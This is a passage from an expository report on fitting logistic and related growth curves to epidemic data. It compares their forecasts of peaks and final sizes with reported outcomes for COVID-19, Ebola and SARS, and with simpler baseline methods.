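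The logarithm makes the peak date less sensitive than the final size. Estimates of K for South Korea differed by a factor of more than 15 within a week, but the estimated peak dates ranged only from 23 February to 5 March, and the later fit gave 1 March. That 11-day range is still wide for a fast outbreak, because the steep middle part of the curve, which contains most of the cases, also lasted about 11 days at the growth rate from the later fit.

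Estimates of the peak date can be quite precise once the data reach the peak. For fits to data up to the highest daily count, Debecker and Modis give typical errors, with 90% confidence, of 20% for the final size, 5% for the growth rate and one day for the peak date. These figures again come from simulated logistic curves, so they don't include any error from fitting a logistic curve to an epidemic that doesn't follow one.

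Before an epidemic peaks, the estimated peak date tends to move later with each new day of data. In each of Batista's first six fits for China, from 31 January to 5 February, the estimated peak was the day before the last day of data. Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic in which individuals infect one another. The estimated peak stayed close to the day of the forecast until the real peak, around day 20.

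Modis's explanation is that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, whatever program the forecaster uses. A brief slowdown from chance, a weekend or late reports can then look like the turning point. This error matters more in practice than an equally uncertain final size, because a government that believes the peak has passed may relax its precautions.

In a study of a real wave, *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, Keeling and Dyson (2024) also found that reliable forecasts needed data extending close to the peak. They examined the Omicron wave of COVID-19 in England in the winter of 2021–22, using transmission models instead of logistic curves. They tested forecasts of the height of the peak in daily hospital admissions, not its date. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on logistic peak dates, but the forecasting problem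 is similar because early data show the growth rate and little else.

In simulated SIR epidemics that peaked on day 50, fits to the first 40 days or fewer reliably recovered only the growth rate. In a population of 100,000, projections of the peak became accurate only close to the peak. In populations of one million and ten million, where chance matters less, they became accurate somewhat sooner, but early projections were still much too high.

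For the real wave, Keeling and Dyson refitted a detailed model every five days from 7 December 2021 to 16 January 2022. Using data up to mid-December, and assuming that Omicron differed from the earlier Delta variant only in how easily it spread, they projected peaks above 20,000 admissions a day. A version that also estimated Omicron's severity, duration of infection and ability to escape immunity projected lower peaks as data accumulated. Most of its projections did not capture the true peak until the data ran to 11 January, and not all of them did until 16 January, when admissions were already clearly falling.

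The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the refits used complete records, while forecasters at the time had no data updates from 18 December to 5 January. But it was harder than the logistic case, because people became more cautious during December and the growth rate changed. The delay therefore reflects changing behaviour as well as the difficulty of estimating a fixed curve.

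### What prior information about K can add

Forecasters can use outside knowledge to constrain K, but much of it is too vague to help. For example, the number of people infected can't exceed the population, unless people catch the disease twice, but this limit is usually far too high to constrain a forecast of reported cases. In Liberia in 2014, the forecast final size was about 0.1% of the population, so the limit was about a thousand times the estimate.

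Sandberg and colleagues also mention that, in a population P that mixes at random, new infections begin to decline once P(1 − 1/R0) people are immune, where R0 is the basic reproduction number. This is only a rough guide to the final size, because people keep catching the disease during the decline. With an R0 of 2, the formula gives half the population, but a simple SIR epidemic would infect about 80%. Forecasters also need to know what share of infections the authorities will report, and both that share and R0 are uncertain early in an outbreak of a new disease.

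Another suggestion is to treat an estimate of K from before the peak as a lower limit. Modis partly does this by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. An early estimate is also unsafe as a lower limit when the data show no sign of slowing, since it may rise towards the highest value the program allows. With 20 observations, Karami and colleagues estimated K at around 700,000 to 970,000 for an outbreak of 20,000.

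Knowing the ceiling reliably does help. Keeling and Dyson also fitted S-shaped curves to Omicron's share of infections in each English region. The ceiling of such a curve is close to 100%, apart from testing errors, so the main unknowns are the growth rate and the midpoint. The curves fitted the first half of December well, with growth rates of about 0.4 per day. But on about 13 December the rate fell to roughly 0.2 in every region, which could not have been predicted from the ceiling.

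If the data contain little information about K, the forecast will depend largely on the prior. Keeling and Dyson showed this for the peak in hospital admissions. They fixed the growth rate of their simulated epidemic at its true value and drew the other parameters from their prior distributions, without fitting them to the data. The median projected peak was 233% of the true one. When they changed the prior for the share of infected people who go to hospital so that its average was correct, and kept the growth rate fixed, the median fell to 48%.

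A prior can also include information that no forecaster could have had at the time. For the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, Karami and colleagues restricted the final size, K, to between 28,310 and 30,000, a range based on the complete wave. With that restriction, 20 days of data constrained the other parameters fairly well. A forecaster on day 20 in 1918 would have needed another reason to rule out a final size of 10,000 or 100,000.

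## What if the epidemic does not follow one S-shaped curve?

The fitted K is the final size of the epidemic only if growth per case keeps falling along the same straight line until it reaches zero. If people relax their precautions, a government changes its measures or a new variant arrives, K is at best the size of one wave. More flexible curves can fit slow declines and repeated waves, but their parameters are harder to estimate, and the curves still can't predict the change that starts the next wave.

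### What later waves did to Senegal's final size

In September 2020, Diouf and Ndiaye predicted in *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for COVID-19 community case transmission* that Senegal's community cases would level off at about 5,100. They concluded with an "optimistic estimate" that the pandemic there would end soon. *Analyse de la gestion et des aspects épidémiologiques de l’épidémie COVID-19* (Bousso, Sonko and colleagues, 2023) reports 16,433 community cases by 1 March 2021, and *Epidémiologie et stratégies de riposte contre la COVID-19* (Ndiaye, Sow and colleagues, 2022) reports 46,217 by 30 September 2021. These totals are 3.2 and 9.1 times the predicted final size.

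The table gives Ndiaye and colleagues' dates for the first three waves, with confirmed cases of every kind in the worst month.

| Wave | Period | Cases in the worst month |
|---|---|---|
| First | March to November 2020 | 3,371 (August 2020) |
| Second | December 2020 to May 2021 | 7,805 (February 2021) |
| Third | June to September 2021 | 19,739 (July 2021) |

A fourth wave began at the end of November 2021. In the first week of 2022, cases were 155% higher than in the previous week, according to the Centre des Opérations d’Urgence Sanitaire's *Rapport de Situation COVID-19* (2022).

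Some of the rise in community cases came from weaker contact tracing, because a case counts as "community" when nobody can link it to a known case. Bousso and colleagues report that overloaded district teams put patient care before tracing during the second wave. Community cases made up about 24% of the cases confirmed by the end of August 2020, but 63% of those confirmed by September 2021. If the share had stayed at 24%, Senegal would have had about 17,400 community cases by September 2021, still 3.4 times the forecast.

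Bousso and colleagues attribute the second wave partly to the success against the first, which led people to think the epidemic was over and take fewer precautions. Ndiaye and colleagues add that schools and businesses had reopened. Padane, Diedhiou and colleagues write in *Dynamics of Variants of Concern (VOC) of SARS-CoV-2 during the Different Waves* (2022) that the Alpha variant dominated the second wave, but it accounted for only 34 of the 349 samples they sequenced from that period. The evidence that a variant contributed is stronger for the third wave, when Delta rose to as much as 60% of positive samples in July 2021.

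The forecast also went from too high to too low. In September 2020, the curve predicted about twice as many new cases as Senegal reported, so K was probably too high for the first wave. Later waves brought so many more cases that K was far too low for the whole epidemic.

### What K assumes about the future

The factor 1 − C/K combines every cause of slowing, so a logistic fit does not show whether growth slowed because of lasting immunity or the short-lived effect of a curfew.

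Immunity probably does not explain most of the slowing in Senegal in 2020. After a year, confirmed cases amounted to 0.21% of the population, so most people were still uninfected unless the authorities had missed more than 99% of infections. K was therefore a projection of what would happen if people kept up their precautions and the virus did not change.

### How different departures affect the fit

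A plot of growth per case against the running total, C, shows how each kind of departure affects K. On a long plateau, the same number of people, n, test positive every day. Growth per case is then n/C, which falls along a curve that never reaches zero. A straight line that touches this curve at the latest total reaches zero at exactly twice that total. A forecaster who relies on recent data will therefore estimate, on each day of the plateau, that K is 2C and that the epidemic is peaking that day. A fit to the whole outbreak won't give exactly 2C, but its K will also keep rising.

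A slow decline makes the estimate of K too low. Suppose that daily counts fall by a constant percentage each day after the peak. When 60% of the cases have occurred, the same straight-line calculation predicts only 60% of the remaining cases, and when 80% have occurred, it predicts 80% of the remaining cases. The estimate of K therefore rises toward the true value but stays below it.

During a second wave, growth per case can rise again. The line through the recent points then slopes upwards and gives no final size. A single logistic curve fitted to both waves has only one peak in daily counts, so it misses the trough between the waves, and its final size, K, depends on how much of the second wave the data include.

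Outbreaks in several places may each follow a logistic curve, but their sum usually doesn't. Chowell, Rothenberg and colleagues, in *Sub-epidemic model forecasts for COVID-19 pandemic spread in the USA*, argue that such unsynchronized outbreaks call for models with more than one peak. The problem may not be obvious in national data, because two equally large outbreaks with r = 0.1 per day produce a single hump in the combined daily counts if their peaks are less than about 26 days apart. That hump is wider than either outbreak's own, so a logistic curve fitted to it underestimates the growth rate. If the data end before the second outbreak has grown much, the fit misses up to half of the final size.

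### Why a bending curve need not stop rising

In spring 2020, Castro, Ares and colleagues examined whether Spain's lockdown would make cases peak or only slow their growth (*Predictability*, 2020). They added a group of confined people, who can't catch the disease, to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter this group at one rate and leave it at another. Those who leave either have essential jobs or break the rules.

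While infections are rare compared with the population, the number of infected people eventually grows at the rate

β × leaving rate/(entering rate + leaving rate) − λ

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others without confinement, and λ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The fraction is the share of susceptible people who remain unconfined in the long run. If the result is negative, cases peak and decline. If it is positive, cases keep growing exponentially at a slower rate, until so many people have been infected that immunity stops the growth. The curve bends downwards in both situations while people are moving into confinement, so we can't tell from the bend which outcome will follow.

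Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish records of active cases, recoveries and deaths. They treated 11 March, when schools and universities closed, as the start of confinement, and used data up to 29 March, the day before Spain also closed non-essential businesses. The fit was Bayesian, so it produced many sets of parameters that were compatible with the data. In 26% of these sets (25% in an earlier version of the paper), cases would peak under the measures then in force, while in the rest growth would slow but continue. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecast were nearly opposite outcomes, even though the model closely matched the past data.

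The peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26% probability was wrong, since events with that probability happen about one time in four. The forecast was also based on the mid-March measures, which the government tightened on 30 March. The uncertainty was greatest in regions close to the threshold between slowing and stopping, while in several others the fit gave almost no chance of a peak under the first lockdown.

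Every logistic curve with a finite K has a peak in daily cases, so a logistic model gives a 100% probability that cases will peak, whatever the data. Even a very wide interval for K contains no value that represents growth that slows and then continues. Castro and colleagues make the same objection to the generalized logistic and Gompertz curves, and add that these curves cannot reproduce plateaus like those that lasted for months in Spain and Italy.

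Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic without any noise to find out whether better data would solve the problem. They used the median estimates from the Spanish fit, with β = 0.425 and λ = 0.021 per day, and with people entering confinement at a rate of 6.2% a day and leaving at 0.7%. With these values, about 10% of susceptible people stay unconfined in the long run. The doubling time of active cases lengthens from under two days to about a month, but confinement never makes cases peak. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of the simulated cases, the possible trajectories still varied widely, and 3% of them had a peak.

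Suppose, for example, that the rates are slightly different in a second epidemic, so that people enter confinement at 5.94% a day and leave at 0.1%, with β and λ unchanged. Active cases in the two epidemics differ by less than 2% for the first 18 days of confinement, which is as long as the Spanish data lasted. The second epidemic peaks on day 56, when the first has about twice as many active cases and is still growing.

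Exact data would distinguish these two epidemics, but the fitting method allowed for noise, and its prior kept the assumed noise at a few percent even when the curve matched every point. The simulation therefore suggests that errors much smaller than those in real case counts can hide whether an epidemic will peak.

### Curves with a different shape

Several extensions of the logistic curve allow it to be asymmetric or to start with growth that is not exponential. The table gives new cases per day in each model and the share of total cases that have occurred by the peak.

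| Curve | New cases per day | Purpose of the change | Share of K at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | rC(1 − C/K) | – | 50% |
| Generalized logistic | rC^p(1 − C/K) | p below 1 slows early growth | p/(1 + p) |
| Richards | rC(1 − (C/K)^a) | a makes the rise and decline unequal | (1 + a)^(−1/a) |
| Gompertz | rC ln(K/C) | slower decline without an extra parameter | 37% |
| Generalized Richards | rC^p(1 − (C/K)^a) | combines p and a | (p/(p + a))^(1/a) |

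In the generalized logistic curve, p ranges from 0 to 1. At p = 1 early growth is exponential, and at p = 0 the number of new cases per day is initially constant. At p = 0.5 the early total grows roughly with the square of time, which suits a disease that spreads mainly within households or local groups. Daily new cases then peak when a third of the final total has occurred, instead of half as at p = 1.

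The exponent a in the Richards curve controls how soon the ceiling begins to slow growth. Daily counts grow at the rate r early in the epidemic and fall at the rate ar as cumulative cases approach K, so the decline is slower than the rise when a is below 1 and faster when a is above 1. When a = 1, the curve is logistic.

In the Gompertz curve, growth per case falls by the same percentage every day. Daily cases peak early, with 63% of all cases still to come. The curve has the same number of parameters as the logistic curve, and the Richards curve turns into it as *a* approaches zero if *r* increases to keep *ar* constant. Crossley and Baker (2026) note in *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics* that logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves are hard to tell apart at first, even though they slow down for mathematically different reasons.

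The extra parameter in the Richards curve can make an early estimate of the final size, K, almost arbitrary. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how far growth per case has fallen from its starting value. The next table shows the final size this implies, as a multiple of the cases so far.

| Fall in growth per case so far | K if a = 0.5 | K if a = 1 (logistic) | K if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 × C | 10 × C | 3.2 × C |
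| 50% | 4 × C | 2 × C | 1.4 × C |
| 90% | 1.23 × C | 1.11 × C | 1.05 × C |

After a 10% fall, the forecast final size could be 3 or 100 times the present total, depending on a. The logistic curve avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that a is 1. The data can determine a only once growth has slowed enough to show the shape of the slowdown. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) likewise finds that noise limits how accurately such parameters can be estimated, even when perfect data would determine them.

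A flexible curve can also fail to predict a slow decline. Moirano, Richiardi and colleagues (2020), in *Approaches to Daily Monitoring of the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak in Northern Italy*, fitted the generalized logistic curve to daily cases in Lombardy, adding five days of data at a time. With data up to 21 March 2020, the curve predicted continued growth. With five more days of data, it showed the peak but predicted far too fast a decline. The predictions began to look reasonable only after mid-April, when the data included much of the slow decline. Moirano and colleagues suggest that increased testing may have kept reported cases up.

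Moirano and colleagues also fitted the generalized Richards curve, which has one more parameter. Its forecasts were more uncertain but otherwise very similar, and the researchers took the similarity as support for both models. This support is weak because both curves were fitted to the same data and assume a single wave with a fixed ceiling.

### Adding up several outbreaks

Another approach is to represent an epidemic as a sum of smaller outbreaks. In Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019), in *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, each of these "sub-epidemics" follows a generalized logistic curve with its own final size:

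dC_i/dt = rC_i^p(1 − C_i/K_i)

The next sub-epidemic starts when the current one passes a threshold number of cases, C_thr. The final sizes shrink according to

K_i = K_0 exp(−q(i − 1))

where K_0 is the size of the first sub-epidemic and q controls how much smaller each one is than the last. The chain stops when a sub-epidemic is too small to reach the threshold. Five parameters, r, p, K_0, q and C_thr, can therefore describe a plateau, a slow decline or a series of waves.

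The 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore had two overlapping waves, in mid-March and early April, that came largely from different healthcare settings. In short-term forecasts, the sub-epidemic model predicted the second surge, while the logistic and Richards curves could not. Later versions of the sub-epidemic model combine several fits. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, a study of mpox, averages the two highest-ranked fits.

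The final size can be very sensitive to q. If the first sub-epidemic has 1,000 cases and the threshold is 300, a q of 0.5 gives four sub-epidemics and a total of about 2,200 cases, while a q of 0.1 gives fourteen sub-epidemics and about 7,900 cases. Data from the first sub-epidemic cannot be used to estimate q, because q affects only the later ones. Chowell and colleagues warn that different combinations of parameters can fit the same data equally well but give different forecasts. They suggest restricting the parameters to plausible ranges, which helps only if the forecaster has good reasons for the limits.

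### Fitting an outbreak in stages

Forecasters can also give each wave its own curve, without assuming any relationship between the waves' sizes. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a Richards curve to each of the two phases of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The table shows some of the fits to the second phase, using data from 28 April.

| Last day of data (2003) | r | a | Estimated maximum number of cases |
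|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 0.557 | 3.87 | 223 (200–247) |
| 29 May | 0.236 | 1.55 | 271 (241–302) |
| 31 May | 0.321 | 2.20 | 253 (244–261) |
| 6 June | 0.367 | 2.58 | 249 (247–250) |

Between 25 and 29 May, the estimates of r and a both fell by more than half, while the estimated maximum rose by only about a fifth. The estimated maximum stabilized quickly because the outbreak was nearly over, but the estimates of r and a were still changing in June.

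A staged fit can include a new stage only after that stage has started and produced data. In Toronto, cases began to accelerate again on 27 April, and the method could detect this by 2 May, when its estimate of the turning point no longer converged. It took seven days to detect the peak of 24 May. These delays are short enough for the method to be useful for monitoring.

Batista took a similar approach to COVID-19 in 2020. His program fitVirusXX adds up logistic curves that start at different times:

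C(t) = K1/(1 + exp(−r1(t − t1))) + K2/(1 + exp(−r2(t − t2))) + …

Each wave has its own size, growth rate and peak time, so every additional wave adds three parameters. Batista notes on the program's MathWorks page that the amount of data limits how many curves can be fitted. He considers a sum of curves better than a single curve when an epidemic lasts a long time, but intends it for daily monitoring and "NOT for long-term forecasting". The predicted final size is the sum of the wave sizes, K1 + K2 + ..., so it includes only waves already visible in the data. A forecast made in September 2020 could not have included the wave that began in Senegal that December.

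## How accurate have these forecasts been in practice?

Logistic forecasts of cumulative cases have often stayed within a few percent of the actual count for five to ten days. Their errors in new cases were larger, and actual totals exceeded most of the predicted final sizes within weeks or months. In a comparison of methods for forecasting US daily cases, repeating the latest daily count scored better than any single growth curve.

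### Liberia in 2014

In autumn 2014, two forecasts for the Ebola epidemic in Liberia differed by a factor of more than 50. Chowell and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 26 running totals of cases, starting on 18 June, and estimated a final size of about 5,000 reported cases (95% interval 4,574 to 5,445). They compared it with a transmission model that assumed cases were still growing exponentially. That model projected that about 27% of people in Monrovia, the capital, would catch Ebola by late 2015 if no control measures were added, which is over 270,000 infections in a city of more than a million.

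Liberia eventually reported about 10,700 confirmed, probable and suspected cases. The logistic forecast was about half of that, and even the upper end of its interval was far below the reported total. The other projection was more than 25 times the reported total, although unreported infections would narrow that gap somewhat. It also assumed no new measures, but both behaviour and the international response changed, so the outcome is not a fair test of it.

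The logistic curve correctly indicated whether growth had begun to slow, which was the most urgent question. It also matched the 14 most recent daily reports, which Chowell and colleagues had left out of the fit. But it predicted only half of the final total, so its short-term accuracy did not make its estimate of the final size reliable. In Sierra Leone and Guinea, the estimated final size kept rising as the team added data, and in Guinea they could fit only the later of two phases.

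### 251 countries and regions in spring 2020

The broadest test of a logistic forecast is *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020). Kriston fitted a five-parameter logistic curve to cumulative COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020 and published the forecasts in early April, before anyone knew the outcome. In this hierarchical model, each region's parameters varied around a shared average, so the estimates for regions with little data also drew on data from other regions. This mattered because the median region had only 25 days of data and 139 cases.

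The table compares forecast totals with reported totals. The last column combines the two before it. A forecast is within a factor of three if it is at least a third of the reported total and at most three times that total.

| Horizon | Average error, ignoring sign | More than three times too high | Less than a third of the total | Within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 109% | 7% of regions | 12% of regions | 80% of regions |
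| One month | 213% | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Two months | 425% | 20% | 29% | 52% |

A few very large overestimates raise the averages, so the last column better represents a typical region. Getting four out of five regions within a factor of three after two weeks is respectable for so little data, but still much too imprecise for planning hospital beds. Kriston also reports that the median error was always below 20%, but this is a median of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel.

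Kriston describes the two-week accuracy as very high, partly because R² was 0.98. But R² was still 0.93 at two months, when almost half the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of three. Kriston calculated R² from logarithms, using a regression without an intercept. In such a regression, software normally compares the forecasts with a prediction of zero, which on a log scale means one case in every region and is easy to beat. The intraclass correlation, which measures absolute agreement, fell more, from 0.94 at two weeks to 0.68 at two months.

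Part of the error was already present on the last day of data, when the fitted total in the median region was about a third below the reported total. Starting each forecast from the latest reported total would have removed this part of the error.

The largest errors were in places where the epidemic did not follow the average course. Bangladesh had reported more than 400 times as many cases as forecast after two months, and Belarus about 41 times as many after one month. Austria, which controlled its first wave quickly, had reported about a quarter of the forecast total after two months. Kriston attributes such errors to the assumption that control measures had similar timing and effects everywhere, and advises against applying the results beyond the early phase of an epidemic.

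Kriston did not compare the model with a simple baseline, and a total is much easier to forecast when most of the cases are already in it. In badly affected places, however, totals were growing so fast that cases already counted cannot explain most of the accuracy. The US total rose from about 141,000 on 29 March to 492,000 on 10 April, so a forecast of no further cases would have been 71% too low.

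### South Africa and the cases already counted

Reddy, Shkedy and colleagues (2021), in *Short-term real-time prediction of total number of reported COVID-19 cases*, fitted three growth curves to South Africa's running case totals up to 22 June 2020, when the country had 101,590 cases. They concluded that the method was reliable for at most ten days. Subtracting 101,590 from the forecast and reported totals leaves only the new cases since that date, so the forecast error can be measured on those alone.

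| 2020 | Reported total | Share already reported on 22 June | Logistic: error in total | Logistic: error in new cases | Richards: error in total | Richards: error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 124,590 | 82% | +2.9% | +15.9% | +0.4% | +2.4% |
| 1 July | 159,333 | 64% | −0.3% | −0.8% | −6.5% | −17.8% |
| 6 July | 205,721 | 49% | −6.0% | −11.9% | −17.0% | −33.6% |
| 11 July | 264,184 | 38% | −12.6% | −20.5% | −28.8% | −46.8% |
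| 22 July | 381,798 | 27% | −19.0% | −25.9% | −45.3% | −61.7% |

The two kinds of error are linked by

error in total = error in new cases × share of the total that is new

On 26 June, only 18% of the reported total was new, so an error of 15.9% in new cases produced an error of 2.9% in the total. A forecast of no new cases would have put the total just 18% too low. By 22 July, nearly three quarters of the total was new, and the two errors were much closer in size.

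The logistic forecast for 1 July was excellent by either measure. But Reddy and colleagues call the forecast for 26 June a five-day forecast, although that date is four days after 22 June, so the forecasts and reports may be misaligned by a day. South Africa was then reporting about 6,000 cases a day, which is 5% of the total for 26 June but about a quarter of the new cases since 22 June, so the small errors in new cases are less certain than they look.

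The national forecast for 26 June was too high, but separate forecasts for the three provinces with the most cases were all too low. The errors in total cases were 1% in the Western Cape, 11% in Gauteng and 12% in the Eastern Cape. The errors in new cases since 22 June were larger, at 9%, 38% and 52%, so the Eastern Cape forecast predicted only about half the new cases the province reported.

The models' forecasts of deaths also differed much more in new deaths than in total deaths. The models forecast between 145 and 437 additional deaths within five days, a threefold difference. Adding the 1,991 deaths already reported gives totals of 2,136 to 2,428, a difference of only 14%.

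The Richards curve had the best Akaike information criterion of the three but gave the worst forecasts from 1 July onwards. The prediction intervals were also far too narrow. For each curve, the 95% interval contained the reported total on only one of the six dates that Reddy and colleagues checked. They suggest combining the intervals of all three curves. The combined interval contains the totals for 26 June and 1 July but misses all the later ones.

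On 12 June, a national group of modellers used a transmission model to forecast 278,000 detected cases by 6 July, 24 days later. This was 35% too high. The logistic curve was more accurate over a similar horizon, with a forecast for 17 July that was 17% too low. But the transmission model's interval, 132,000 to 535,000, contained the reported total, while the logistic interval for 17 July had an upper limit of 278,480, below the reported total of 324,221.

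### The United States in spring 2020

In *Reconstructing and forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States*, Chen, Chen and Chen (2020) followed the advice to fit new cases instead of running totals. They fitted a five-parameter logistic curve to data from 21 March to 4 April. They forecast a peak on 7 April and a final size of 792,548 cases, with a 95% interval of 789,162 to 795,934. The table gives their forecasts for the next six days.

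| April 2020 | Reported total | Error in total | Reported new cases | Curve's new cases | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 330,891 | +5.4% | 26,065 | 32,352 | +24% |
| 6 | 374,329 | +1.9% | 43,438 | 32,830 | −24% |
| 7 | 395,011 | +4.9% | 20,682 | 32,860 | +59% |
| 8 | 427,460 | +4.6% | 32,449 | 32,436 | 0% |
| 9 | 459,165 | +4.3% | 31,705 | 31,582 | −0.4% |
| 10 | 492,416 | +3.6% | 33,251 | 30,340 | −9% |

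The curve's total for the six days was only 2.6% too high. The large errors on 6 and 7 April nearly cancel, so they probably came mostly from uneven reporting.

On 4 April, the curve's total was already 12,029 cases above the reported count. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to cases the authorities had missed. Their calculation cannot distinguish undetected cases from an error in the curve, because it counts every shortfall from the curve as undetected cases.

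The forecast failed in its second week, when its predicted daily counts began to fall. The published parameters imply about 10,000 new cases on 21 April and a total of about 728,000. Chen and colleagues, who were revising their paper at the time, note that daily counts were still between 26,000 and 35,000 and that the total had passed 800,000. The forecast was therefore more than 60% too low for new cases and at least 9% too low for the total. The country had already exceeded the predicted final size, and by the end of 2020 it had reported about 20 million cases, 25 times that size.

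Chen and colleagues suggest that the early data came mostly from New York and New Jersey, where cases had levelled off while they were still rising in other states. The narrow interval around the final size did not account for this difference because it was calculated as if the whole country were following one curve.

The first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, released in March 2020, had similar problems forecasting deaths. It fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative death rates. In early April, its central forecast was about 60,000 US deaths by August. The country passed that number before the end of April and had more than 150,000 deaths by early August. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked the daily forecasts for individual states and found that the next day's deaths fell outside the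 model's 95% intervals as much as 70% of the time, when about 5% would be expected.

More flexible curves also produced poor long-term forecasts. In August 2020, Li and colleagues used the generalized Richards curve to forecast 13.1 million US cases by the end of 2020 and 13.4 million by the end of 2021. The reported totals were about 20 million and 55 million. The curve predicted only about 0.3 million cases in 2021 because it assumes that the current wave is the last. The alternatives were also wrong for both dates. An SIR model forecast 106 million and 187 million cases, while ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and errors, forecast 10 million and 22 million.

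### Growth curves against simpler methods

A persistence forecast repeats the latest daily count. The published daily counts are enough to calculate one for three of the logistic forecasts in this report. The table compares total new cases over each forecast period.

| Forecast | Last day of data | Days ahead | Reported new cases | Logistic forecast | Persistence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
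| China | 2 March 2020 | 5 | 544 | 320 (−41%) | 625 (+15%) |
| United States | 4 April 2020 | 6 | 187,590 | 192,400 (+3%) | 165,726 (−12%) |
| Senegal | 19 September 2020 | 6 | 72 | 185 (+157%) | 72 (0%) |

Persistence, which repeats the last day's count, did better than the logistic forecast in China and Senegal. Its exact match in Senegal was luck, because repeating the average of the last six days instead would have given 103 cases. That is 43% too high but still much closer than the logistic forecast.

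In the United States, where cases were still growing, the logistic curve did better at first. Its average daily error over the six days was about 5,400 cases, compared with 6,500 for persistence. By 21 April, persistence was more accurate. Its forecast was still 27,621 cases a day, within the range the country was reporting, while the curve had fallen to about 10,000.

Three forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but larger comparisons also find that growth curves do relatively well in the early phase. Li and colleagues compared six growth curves, an SIR model and ARIMA in the 20 countries with the most cases. They started each series at 100 cases, fitted the models to at least seven days of data and forecast the next three days. The growth curves clearly beat the SIR model and ARIMA in the early phase, and ARIMA performed below average in every country. No growth curve was best everywhere;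 the generalized Richards curve had the lowest average error in seven countries and the generalized logistic curve in four.

Later in the epidemic, all the models did about equally well, perhaps partly because the score is calculated from running totals. When the total is large, three days of new cases are a small share of it, so almost any method will have a small percentage error. Li and colleagues did not include a persistence forecast, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from cases already counted.

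Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, using daily counts, in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*. They compared ten models on three US waves between June 2020 and October 2021. They fitted each model either to the latest 10 days or to a longer stretch of 30 to 80 days, and forecast 5 to 30 days ahead. The combinations of wave, fitting period and horizon give 12 settings, with six forecasts in each.

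The next table shows the results averaged over the 12 settings. The weighted interval score measures how close a forecast and its intervals are to the reported counts, and lower values are better. Simple exponential smoothing uses a weighted average of past counts as its forecast, with the most weight on the latest ones.

| Method | Average weighted interval score | Coverage of 95% intervals | Settings in which it beat persistence |
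|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized logistic curve | 66,400 | 18% | 0 of 12 |
| Richards curve | 56,600 | 19% | 0 of 12 |
| Gompertz curve | 49,900 | 31% | 0 of 12 |
| Persistence | 26,500 | 74% | – |
| Equal average of all ten models | 25,400 | 76% | 7 of 12 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 25,200 | 53% | 7 of 12 |
| Best ensemble with adaptive weights | 24,400 | 91% | 6 of 12 |

None of the three growth curves beat persistence in any setting. The gap was largest in the winter wave, when the generalized logistic curve's score was 5.5 times that of persistence for 10-day forecasts from a 10-day fit. It was smallest in the third wave, when a Gompertz curve fitted over a longer period scored 4.5% worse than persistence, also for 10-day forecasts.

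The scores were poor partly because the forecast intervals were too narrow. On central forecasts alone, the Gompertz curve had a lower root mean squared error than persistence in two of the 12 settings, but the generalized logistic curve had a higher error than persistence in all 12.

The short fitting periods also put growth curves at a disadvantage. Ten days from the middle of a wave contain little information about its final size, and the generalized logistic curve often fitted even those ten days poorly. The longer periods are a fairer test, but the curves performed worse there too. Karami and colleagues used the final, corrected data, so none of the methods was tested on data still subject to the late revisions that forecasters face during an epidemic.

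### Ensembles and general forecasting models

The best ensemble in this comparison combined forecasts from ten models, including the three growth curves. Its average score was about 8% better than that of persistence and 3% better than that of simple exponential smoothing, but it did worse than persistence in half the settings. Its clearest advantage was that its 95% intervals contained 91% of the reported counts. Karami and colleagues did not test the ensemble without the growth curves, so it is unclear whether the curves contributed to its success.

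Ensembles made entirely of logistic-type curves have done well at forecasting coronavirus levels in US sewage, which depend on infections but not on how many people get tested. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) made 133 weekly forecasts between March 2022 and September 2024, each from the latest ten weeks of data. Their sub-epidemic models added up one or two generalized logistic curves, and the best ensemble weighted the three highest-ranked fits equally.

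At the national level, ARIMA was slightly better one week ahead, with a weighted interval score of 0.35 against 0.38 for the ensemble. At three weeks the ensemble was better, with 0.56 against 0.61. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 91% of the observations one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead, far more than the single growth curves' intervals did in the US case data. The ranking also varied by region. In the South, ARIMA had the lowest average error at three and four weeks, while in the West the ensemble was already better at one week.

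The ensemble's average national error was 40 to 46% lower than the baseline's. But the baseline was a straight line through the last ten weeks, which forecasts poorly whenever a wave turns. Alhassan and colleagues did not test persistence, so the size of this improvement cannot be compared with the results for daily cases.

Forecasters can now also use general models pretrained on large collections of time series from many fields. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 40 epidemic datasets covering eight diseases. Two of these pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest median errors at short, medium and long horizons (7, 14 and 30 days for daily data). Simpler machine-learning methods sometimes did better on short series with many zeros.

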